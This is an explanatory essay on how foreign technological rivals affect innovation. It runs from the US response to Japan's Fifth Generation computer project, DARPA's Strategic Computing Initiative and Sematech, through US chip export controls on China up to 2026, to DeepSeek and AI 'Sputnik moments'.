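By the mid-1980s many American politicians worried about Japanese computers and chips as much as about Soviet weapons. Japan was an ally that relied on American troops for its defence, so the United States risked losing sales and prestige to it but did not risk war. The contest shows how governments respond when a foreign country threatens only their industries. A few years later the Soviet threat faded, which makes it possible to compare American innovation with and without a military rival.

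### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. Early plans included a machine that would translate between Japanese and English with 90 percent accuracy. The project's statement of goals, *Aim of the Project*, identifies logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. A programmer would enter general rules and facts such as "Kyoto is in Japan" and "Japan is in Asia", and the computer would work out that Kyoto is in Asia. Long chains of inference are slow, so the engineers planned to divide them among many processors working in parallel.

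The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). They built several working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel assessed the results in June 1992 (Bibel 1992, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). He praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. He put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but thought it unfair to judge basic research by that standard and expected large benefits in the long run.

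Those benefits never came from the machines themselves. Ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that special computers for logic soon lost their speed advantage. The more basic problem was that people had to write down every fact and rule by hand, and nobody managed to do this for something as varied as everyday language. According to a New York Times report from June 1992, which the economist Thayer Watkins quotes, one benefit was the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

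### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States responded through DARPA, the Pentagon agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, more than twice the Japanese budget, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its support. The responsible official feared that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

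Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and that together they could produce machine intelligence. His boss, Robert Cooper, had to get the money, so he linked the idea to President Ronald Reagan's military build-up and to Congress's fear of Japan, which many members found more alarming than the Soviet Union. Computer scientists were worried too, but they also saw the Japanese project as a way to get more funding. Roland and Shiman think it is futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without Japan.

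The planned computers were meant to see, hear, speak and think like a person, and to carry out ten billion instructions a second, a speed an ordinary phone can now exceed. To win over the armed forces, Cooper also promised each service a product. Much of the plan depended on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| A driverless vehicle for the army | Cancelled, though related university vehicles kept improving |
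| An electronic assistant for air force pilots | Some useful parts, then cancelled |
| Battle planning for the navy | Two expert systems that the navy used |
| Understanding speech and language | Met or exceeded the targets set in 1983 |
| One general expert system for many tasks | Never achieved |
| Computers with very many processors | Worked, but were hard to program |

One planning program, DART, helped organise transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Some people said DART justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative. But the initiative did not produce machine intelligence, and by the late 1980s DARPA had quietly turned to building faster computers for scientific calculation.

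Poor management was partly to blame. The three people who had shaped the programme left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Reagan protected his missile defence programme from the cuts, so other military research lost more. Roland and Shiman put more weight on a problem that better managers could not have solved. Apollo's managers could coordinate its parts because engineers already had them or knew roughly how to make them. AI researchers still had to invent some of the most important parts, and nobody could schedule those inventions.

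Both countries also relied mainly on AI systems whose knowledge was written by hand. Neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of today's AI, had some influence on DARPA's programme in the late 1980s but lost favour before the programme ended. A larger budget might not have changed this, because the computers and datasets of the time were far too small for modern methods. Competition with Japan led the American government to spend more on AI, but it did not help anyone choose the right method.

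The most lasting results were less glamorous, such as DARPA's expansion of MOSIS, a service that let university researchers design their own chips and have them made. But DARPA left computer networks out of the initiative until the late 1980s. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while DARPA was spending heavily on AI.

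The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these ten years. Roland and Shiman give DARPA only part of the credit, and they note that some of its supporters believed the Japanese had taken the wrong approach from the start. As with the missile gap, Americans had reacted to a foreign programme that was much less dangerous than it looked.

### Sematech

Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales in 1986, and many people believed that research projects their government had organised in the 1970s had helped them. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers could threaten national security. The same year, 14 American companies founded Sematech, a joint research organisation. The Department of Defense paid about half of Sematech's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

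Sematech's task was to improve the way American companies made chips, though it was not allowed to sell any itself. One of its first goals was to reduce the width of the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, which would fit about ten times as many circuits into the same area. It soon changed its plans and spent more on projects with the companies that make chip-making equipment, going from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining about the new direction. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, which reviews earlier joint research, reports that about 80 percent of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

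Joint research can raise companies' spending if they commit to projects that none would pay for alone because competitors would benefit too. It can also lower their spending if they share work that each was already doing. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, show how much sharing could save. If 14 equal members each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches the money, the shared research budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of shared research is worth only 10 cents of a member's own research, each member still gets the equivalent of 2.8 percent of its sales for 1 percent. It can then cut its total research spending by 1.8 percent of sales and learn just as much.

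Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that Sematech led its members to spend about $300 million less a year on research. They concluded that the companies were mainly sharing research, which they had good reason to do without a subsidy. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious errors in the published numbers. One estimate was a hundred times too large and is practically zero when corrected. A version that gives more weight to large companies still shows research spending falling by about 1.5 percent of sales. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and years, the results became too imprecise to settle the question. They also point out that sharing early research can make later stages profitable, in which case companies would do more research overall.

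Sematech's members kept paying after the government stopped in 1996, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that it was useful. It does not show that Sematech rescued the industry. By the time American companies regained the lead in world sales in 1993, the yen had risen sharply, Korean companies were taking the memory chip market from Japan, and Intel was earning most of its money from microprocessors. In the late 1990s Sematech admitted foreign companies and became International Sematech, a step that would have been hard to imagine in a contest with the Soviet Union.

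The Japanese challenge also led Congress to relax antitrust rules for joint research in 1984. Under the old rules, a project like Sematech would have been legally risky. Fear of an ally's industry was thus enough to bring new money and some reform, though on a much smaller scale than after Sputnik.

### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is Ding's third case, after Britain and the United States. In the 1980s it led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, so leading-sector theory implies that it should have become the leading economy, as many people expected at the time. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread more slowly through the rest of its economy. In the mid-1990s the United States had nearly three times as many personal computers per person as Japan.

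He traces the difference to training. American universities created computer science departments early and expanded them quickly, and in 1986 alone they awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computing. Japanese universities were slower, partly because the education ministry controlled what they could offer, and companies trained many of their own programmers. A project that trained perhaps a few thousand engineers over ten years could not make up for this.

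The theory explains why Japan failed to gain from computers in the late 1990s better than it explains why Japan stopped catching up. Japan's growth slowed sharply after share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its banks spent years dealing with bad loans. American productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995, so computers cannot have caused the first years of the divergence. Japanese workers were also already producing roughly a third less per hour than Americans around 1990, because Japan's farms, shops and offices were inefficient, even though its car and electronics factories were very efficient.

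A shortage of engineers may not have been the main obstacle to using computers well, either. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned companies in Britain gained more from computers than companies there with other foreign owners. These companies could hire from the same pool of British workers, so management must have mattered too. This supports Ding's emphasis on the use of technology, but not his explanation for it.

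### After the Soviet Union

The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. American spending on defence research then fell by roughly half as a share of national income, while productivity growth roughly doubled.

| Year | Defence research as a share of national income | Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.8% | 1973–1995 | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 0.4% | 1995–2004 | 3% a year |
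| 2010 | 0.5% | 2005–2015 | 1.4% a year |

The country's total research spending dipped from about 2.7 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to 2.4 percent in 1994, but was back near its old level by 2000. Meanwhile the federal government's share of research funding dropped from almost half to about a quarter. Moretti and colleagues found that defence research encourages private research, so one would expect private spending to have fallen too. If there was such an effect, the growth of commercial computing, telecommunications and medicine more than made up for it.

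So the American economy did not need an active great-power rivalry to grow quickly. Some of the growth may have come from the end of the Cold War, which freed engineers for civilian work and helped balance the government's budget. The fastest gains were in computer and chip manufacturing and in businesses that used computers heavily, such as retail, wholesale trade and finance.

But Cold War spending had funded much of the early development of computers, chips and the internet, so the surge may have been a delayed result of military research. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) cites research that found a lag of about 40 years between invention and productivity growth for both the electric dynamo and the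 computer.

This explanation can be made to fit almost any date. Counting forty years from ENIAC, the American army's first electronic computer, gives 1986, just before Solow's joke. Counting from Fairchild's first sales of chips for Apollo gives 2002, when the surge was nearly over. A delayed return is still plausible, since businesses could hardly have bought cheap computers in 1995 if nobody had developed them earlier. But we can't tell from the length of the lag how much of the return came from military money and how much from the companies that spent those decades making computers cheaper and easier to use.

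Both explanations look incomplete when applied to Western Europe. Its governments also cut military spending after 1989, and its companies could buy the same computers and use the same internet, technologies that the rivalry had helped to create. Yet growth in output per hour there slowed from about 2.4 percent a year before 1995 to about 1.5 percent in the following decade.

Secrecy and military restrictions may have delayed some of the civilian benefits. The Global Positioning System began as a military project in the 1970s, and for years the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Bill Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and civilian receivers became several times more accurate overnight.

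### Is war necessary for economic growth?

Ruttan is also the best-known defender of the view that modern economies owe their main technologies to military demand. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, examines aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. He argues that each industry would have been "substantially delayed" without military support, but not that it would never have existed in peacetime.

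In the late 1940s, Boeing considered building a jet airliner but doubted that early sales could cover development costs. An air force contract for a tanker that could refuel bombers in flight solved the problem and led to the Boeing 707. During the Korean War, IBM decided to make commercial computers, and its first was originally called the Defense Calculator. By 1953, the army was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company laboratory that had invented the device.

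Economic theory gives a reason why private companies might not do this alone. Suppose a better chip would cost 100 to develop and would raise the chip maker's profits by 60 and its customers' profits by 90. The country would gain 50, but the chip maker would lose 40, so it doesn't develop the chip. Its customers then put off designing products that would need it. A government can get the chip developed by paying for the research or buying the early chips. A civilian agency could also do this, but Ruttan thinks the military mattered because it was the part of the American government most willing to pay.

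His cases are less convincing as a test than as history, because he chose six technologies that the military had supported and did not compare them systematically with others. Private companies developed electric power, as he says himself, and it was at least as important as any of the six. Of the six, nuclear power is a doubtful success. The navy's choice of reactor for submarines shaped the commercial industry, experiments with other designs had largely ended by the mid-1960s, and expansion in the United States stopped by the end of the 1970s.

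*Review article*, published by the Economics of Peace and Security Journal, calls the research in Ruttan's book too casual to support its conclusions. At least one figure supports this criticism. Ruttan writes that defence and related buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales as late as 1960, while John Tilton's figures put the defence share at about half. The military was a very important customer either way, but the size of its contribution affects any estimate of how long the industry would have taken to develop without it.

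Ruttan doubted that the military would play this role again. By 2000 it bought only a few percent of the world's chips, so it could no longer steer the industry as it had in 1962. He thought the defence industry's structure had changed too much to produce revolutionary technologies "in the absence of a major war". He did not expect private companies to develop them instead, because their investors were too impatient. Since older technologies eventually stop improving quickly, he predicted that American productivity and incomes would grow more slowly than in the early postwar decades or during the computer boom.

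He was right about growth for at least the next decade, when output per hour rose only about half as fast as in the boom. But growth slowed in western Europe too, and economists disagree about why, so a shortage of military research is only one possible cause.

He was wrong about private companies. In 2008 he thought biotechnology was likely to be the important new general-purpose technology of the early twenty-first century, but AI has since spread through far more of the economy. Governments paid for much of the early academic research on neural networks, including some through DARPA. However, the chips that made large networks practical came from the video game market, and companies paid for most of the later development. Investors were willing to wait years for a return when the possible profits were large enough.

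Ruttan also asks whether it takes a major war, or the threat of one, to mobilise enough scientists and money for a new general-purpose technology. The Center for Global Development called this the most disturbing of the three questions he raises. The covid-19 pandemic provided a partial answer. In May 2020 the American government began Operation Warp Speed, which paid for several vaccines at once and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which would work. Two vaccines based on messenger RNA, a method no company had brought to market before, were in use by December. DARPA had supported the method earlier, and the army helped with logistics. The government used the same tools as in 1942 and 1962, parallel projects and guaranteed purchases, but against a disease rather than a foreign enemy.

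## Chip controls and Chinese innovation, 2018 to 2026

The US government responded to fears of Soviet rockets and Japanese computers mainly by spending more on its own technology. It has also tried to slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It restricted exports to the Soviet Union too, but Soviet industry never relied on American suppliers as much as Chinese industry did in 2018. The chip controls are therefore an unusually direct test of Wang Yi's claim that suppression leads to innovation.

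### From company blacklists to chip rules

The early restrictions targeted particular companies. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks, and the department lifted the ban in July after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. In May 2019 the department added Huawei, ZTE's much larger competitor, to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

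Huawei designed its own phone chips and had the Taiwanese company TSMC make them, so the blacklist did not completely cut off its chip supply. In 2020 the United States extended the ban to chips made abroad with American equipment or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses these, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Many later controls work the same way.

The blacklist also grew to include Chinese supercomputer builders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that announcements of new Chinese machines often led to American sanctions, which probably explains why China now publishes less about them. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, an international ranking. Like Soviet secrecy about missiles, this makes it harder for Americans to judge their rival's strength.

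In October 2022 the United States began to restrict whole classes of product. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it exceeded limits on both its processing rating and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The processing rating is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower data links. A year later the United States dropped the data-link test, and both chips became subject to the controls.

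| Nvidia chip | Processing rating | Data link, gigabytes a second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed at first, but needs a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted since its launch |

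The 2022 rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2024 the US government tightened these controls and put another 140 organisations on the Entity List, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The controls have sometimes loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and later that year agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

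### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, described the aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on shipping chips (BIS 2026).

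Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing rating of 12 million, and data centres that share work over a network count as one.

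The rule's threshold of twelve million equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold, and many developers now use far larger clusters. Without a licence, Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for small projects, but not enough to train a leading model.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier deals could be challenged.

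Congress may soon make the controls harder to relax. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also write a licence requirement for remote access into law. The House could vote on the bill that week.

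*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains the three measures behind these provisions. One would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another would require companies to track chips after export to catch smugglers. The third, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more sales of chip-making machines within 150 days. Negotiators softened the bill so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

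### More patents or better technology?

Patents are the easiest measure of whether the controls made Chinese companies more inventive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patenting in technologies under American restrictions with patenting in other technologies, before and after the restrictions began. American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields, relative to the rest. Chinese inventors' applications in China did not decline significantly, but Chinese companies filed fewer applications in the United States, in Europe and through the international patent system.

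The study attributes the fall in Chinese filings abroad to the loss of the American market, which left companies with less reason to invent. Foreign threats thus affect the demand for technology as well as its supply. But the companies may also have kept inventing and stopped paying for patents in countries where they could no longer sell. The same caution applies to the American filings, because a company that may not sell a chip in China has little reason to patent it there, even if it is still improving its chips.

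More patents would not necessarily mean better technology. The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei measured how separate Chinese and American technologies were in each field by how rarely the two countries' patents cited each other. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents, but with lower productivity and stock market value for Chinese firms. One would expect this if companies invent substitutes for parts they used to buy, because a substitute can be new enough to patent and still be worse or more expensive than the original. However, the result is a correlation, and most of the data predate the chip rules.

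Huawei responded to sanctions by raising its research spending from 14 percent of revenue in 2018 to 21 percent in 2024.

| Year | Huawei's research spending, billion yuan | Average growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40.8 | – |
| 2018 | 101.5 | 26% a year |
| 2024 | 179.7 | 10% a year |

Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the blacklisting than before it. Research spending rose as a share of revenue partly because the sanctions wrecked the company's phone business, which reduced its revenue. The earlier growth of 26 percent a year probably could not have lasted anyway, so these figures don't show that the sanctions reduced research. But looking only at the larger budget is misleading.

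A proper test would compare restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, but similar unrestricted companies are hard to find. The United States tends to blacklist companies because they are successful or linked to the army, and the Chinese government tends to support the same companies. An increase in their research could therefore come from the blacklist, subsidies or growth that was already under way. Few public records would show whether the government gave the subsidies because of the blacklist.

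*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) points out that limits on scientific exchange can slow China only if its inventors depend on American research. It links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared technical phrases to see which countries supplied the ideas. If Chinese inventors increasingly use their own country's science, as the title indicates, such limits will matter less. Controls on equipment could still work, because even with access to published papers on lithography, building the machine takes suppliers and years of practice.

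### Making chips without the best machines

China's push for its own chip industry began before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, when Chinese companies could still buy almost any American chip. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, in 2024. In 2023 the Communist Party also created a commission to direct science and technology policy from the centre. The controls probably made the later funds larger, and they made Chinese companies want Chinese chips, which subsidies had not managed to do. An AI developer that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to put up with a worse processor and unfamiliar software.

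Napoleon's blockade gave French cotton spinners a similarly protected market. But the French could buy or copy the machines they needed, while the Chinese can't easily do either with the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print a chip's circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it sell one to China.

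SMIC, China's leading chip maker, uses older machines and prints the finest layers several times. Suppose a chip has ten such layers and each printing leaves 99 percent of the chips undamaged. If the factory prints each layer once, 90 percent of the chips will work, compared with 67 percent if it prints each layer four times, which also takes about four times as long. Huawei nevertheless began selling a phone with an SMIC chip of the 7-nanometre generation in August 2023, about five years after TSMC had started to produce that generation.

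Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were producing the second generation of this memory and planned to ship the third by 2026. Korean companies had been mass-producing the third since 2022. The study concludes that the gap is narrowing fast, and that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

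Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, does a little over a third as many operations a second as Nvidia's B200. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system of 384 processors has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, but uses about four times as much electricity. The higher electricity use is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere, because China has been adding power plants very quickly.

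Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei also planned to introduce the Ascend 950, with memory of its own design. The 950's processing rating under the American formula is about 8,000, lower than the 910C's 12,800. McGuire, who favours strict controls, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, down from 5 percent in 2025.

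McGuire and the memory researchers may both be right. Chinese companies can make steady progress and still fall further behind in total computing power if Nvidia and TSMC are growing faster. Whether the gap closes probably depends on lithography. News reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype EUV machine, built with the help of former ASML engineers, that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed partly because skilled people emigrated, but no group of emigrants knows how to make all of an EUV machine's roughly 100,000 parts, which come from hundreds of specialised suppliers.

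### Working with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best evidence that the controls stimulated AI research. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and Chinese companies adapted with efficient models and better software. The H800's slow data link was a problem for DeepSeek because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during training. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage this traffic, and scheduled calculations so that the chips kept working while data moved between them. They published their methods, so companies elsewhere could use them too.

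This was real innovation, and the controls clearly influenced its direction, but it is less clear that they increased the amount of innovation. Engineers who spend months getting around a slow data link cannot spend that time on something else, and American companies also have strong commercial reasons to make training cheaper. DeepSeek relied on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, so it was never cut off from American technology. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

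Chinese companies have also learned from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that this could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on their rivals' abilities. Distillation is more diffusion than innovation, because it can help a company catch up cheaply but doesn't help with problems the American model can't solve.

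OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and the new rule threatens the supply of rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter said the company expected releases to be a year or more apart if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its roughly three-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

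The sources are unnamed, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Companies that want Washington to relax a rule, or Beijing to help them, also have reason to complain loudly. The estimate is still believable, because developers need far more chips to train and test a large model than to design one. Doubling the time between releases would not necessarily halve progress, since each release could be a bigger improvement.

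Z.AI's response also offers some support for Wang. In November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If that is true, the same shortage delayed one model and encouraged a more efficient one. But the design would be just as useful on a larger model, so Z.AI would probably do better with both the design and the chips.

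### What American suppliers lost

The controls can also slow innovation in the United States, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American suppliers of the Chinese companies that the U.S. government restricted. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as intended, but had trouble finding new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, and they also had declines in employment and bank lending.

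Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared American exports of controlled products to China with those to other countries between 2017 and 2021, and did not find the effect they expected. The two results are compatible because most controls applied to particular buyers until October 2022. A supplier could lose Huawei as a customer while other Chinese companies bought more of the same product, perhaps to build up stocks.

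A fall in market value reflects what investors expect, but it is weak evidence about research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at thirty companies. It also cites critics who argue that Chinese customers will redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would reduce the revenue that pays for research. That damage would take years to appear, so the 2024 finding does not refute them.

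*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break in the chip trade would reduce American companies' sales by about $77 billion in the first year. If they kept spending roughly 18 percent of sales on research, as the American chip industry does, their research spending would fall by about $14 billion a year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of sales and Chinese companies only $9 billion. The scenario goes well beyond existing policy, and Long's employer, the think tank ITIF, opposes broad controls.

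The AI boom has hidden much of the loss so far. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the first two full financial years after the October 2022 rules, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Faisal reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, but it has stopped selling the H200 there and tells investors to expect no Chinese revenue. China still accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales. Lost Chinese sales would hurt research more if demand elsewhere weakened.

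### A model of lost knowledge

Companies learn from what they import. An engineer who works with a good foreign machine gets ideas for improving her own products, and she loses that source of ideas if the imports stop. Studies of single companies miss this slower kind of damage. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) presents a model of the world economy built around this effect.

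In their model, a producer's new idea combines an original thought with something learned from a supplier. With one industry and two countries, and leaving out a constant, a country's technology improves each year by

$$\Delta\lambda_h=\alpha\left[\pi^{1-\beta}\lambda_h^{\beta}+(1-\pi)^{1-\beta}\lambda_f^{\beta}\right]$$

where λ*ₕ* and λ*_f* are the technology levels of the home and foreign countries, π is the share of inputs that home producers buy at home, and α is the rate at which original ideas arrive. The parameter β measures how much new ideas depend on what producers learn from suppliers. Góes and Bekkers chose the value, 0.44, that best reproduced the average growth of different regions between 2004 and 2019 and the differences between them.

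Suppose that one country's technology level is 1 and the other's is 4, that each buys 70 percent of its inputs at home, and that α is 1. Then all trade between them stops.

| | Improvement with trade | Improvement without trade | Loss | Extra original ideas needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less advanced country | 1.76 | 1.00 | 43% | 76% |
| More advanced country | 2.02 | 1.84 | 9% | 10% |

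Góes and Bekkers model a world divided into a Western bloc and an Eastern one that includes China, Russia and India. They raise the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade falls by 98 percent, and also try a milder version with tariffs 32 percentage points higher. By 2040, real incomes are 8 to 12 percent lower in the Eastern bloc than they would otherwise have been, and 1 to 8 percent lower in the Western one. Technology in the West is hardly affected, so nearly all the Western loss comes from more expensive goods. In a simpler version with two countries, the less advanced one loses much more because it has more to learn from its partner. Losses are smaller in the full model because countries keep trading within their own bloc.

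If only trade in electronics stops, the losses are 0.4 to 1.9 percent. This scenario is the closest to the chip controls, although the controls are even narrower. China's own electronics industry loses about as much technology as it does when all trade stops, but most of its other industries are barely affected.

The estimates depend heavily on β, and the method for choosing it probably exaggerates the role of imports. Poor countries grew faster than rich ones in those years for many reasons, such as better schooling, foreign investment and economic reform. The model accounts for growth in capital and the labour force, but it attributes most of the remaining catch-up to learning from imports. If other causes mattered more, the true β is lower and a break in trade would do less damage.

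The model also leaves out foreign investment, subsidies and neutral countries. More important for Wang's claim, it leaves out decisions about how much research to do. The arrival rate α follows a fixed path, so a country under pressure cannot respond by doing more research, and the model can estimate only the losses. The last column of the table suggests how strong the response would have to be. To keep improving at the same rate, a country well behind its former supplier would need three-quarters more original ideas, while a country close to the frontier would need few more. China is now much closer to the frontier than it was in 2014, the year of the model's trade data, so it loses less by being cut off and can more plausibly make up the difference.

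*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds that flows of technology across borders react far more strongly to political hostility than trade in goods does, especially where patent protection is weak. In its model, companies license their technology abroad and charge more when they fear that a foreign partner will break the contract. The United States gains modestly in this model from a lasting rise in hostility with China but has no economic reason to add export controls, so the case for them depends on how much the government values security.

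### Stimulus against loss

The evidence that chip controls set back Chinese innovation is strongest for the next few years and for anything that needs large numbers of advanced chips. There is also evidence that they stimulate it, most strongly in chip manufacturing, where they gave Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won otherwise. Early customers helped American chipmakers in a similar way in the 1960s, but those customers were buying something new, whereas most of what Chinese companies are now learning to make already exists in Taiwan, Korea or the Netherlands. For the world as a whole, much of this work is duplication, and it occupies some of China's best engineers. It could still lower prices by adding competitors, and some of these competitors may find a better method because they cannot use the usual one, as DeepSeek did on a small scale.

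A Chinese laboratory that can't rent enough chips in 2027 will train one fewer model that year, while a Chinese EUV machine will not make chips in large numbers before about 2030. Controls that delay China until then could also leave it with a complete chip industry of its own, and the United States would have much less to withhold in a later dispute.

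## What drives AI progress in the United States and China

A state can use chip controls to slow a rival's progress in AI, but these controls don't explain why AI advanced so quickly or why companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Companies may have spent this money mainly because they expected to make a profit, in which case they would have spent most of it even without a rival state. Many politicians instead describe the surge as a new Moon race, funded out of fear of a rival.

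### AlphaGo and DeepSeek as "Sputnik moments"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment and wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people had watched the games against Lee Sedol.

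On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump said it was a wake-up call.

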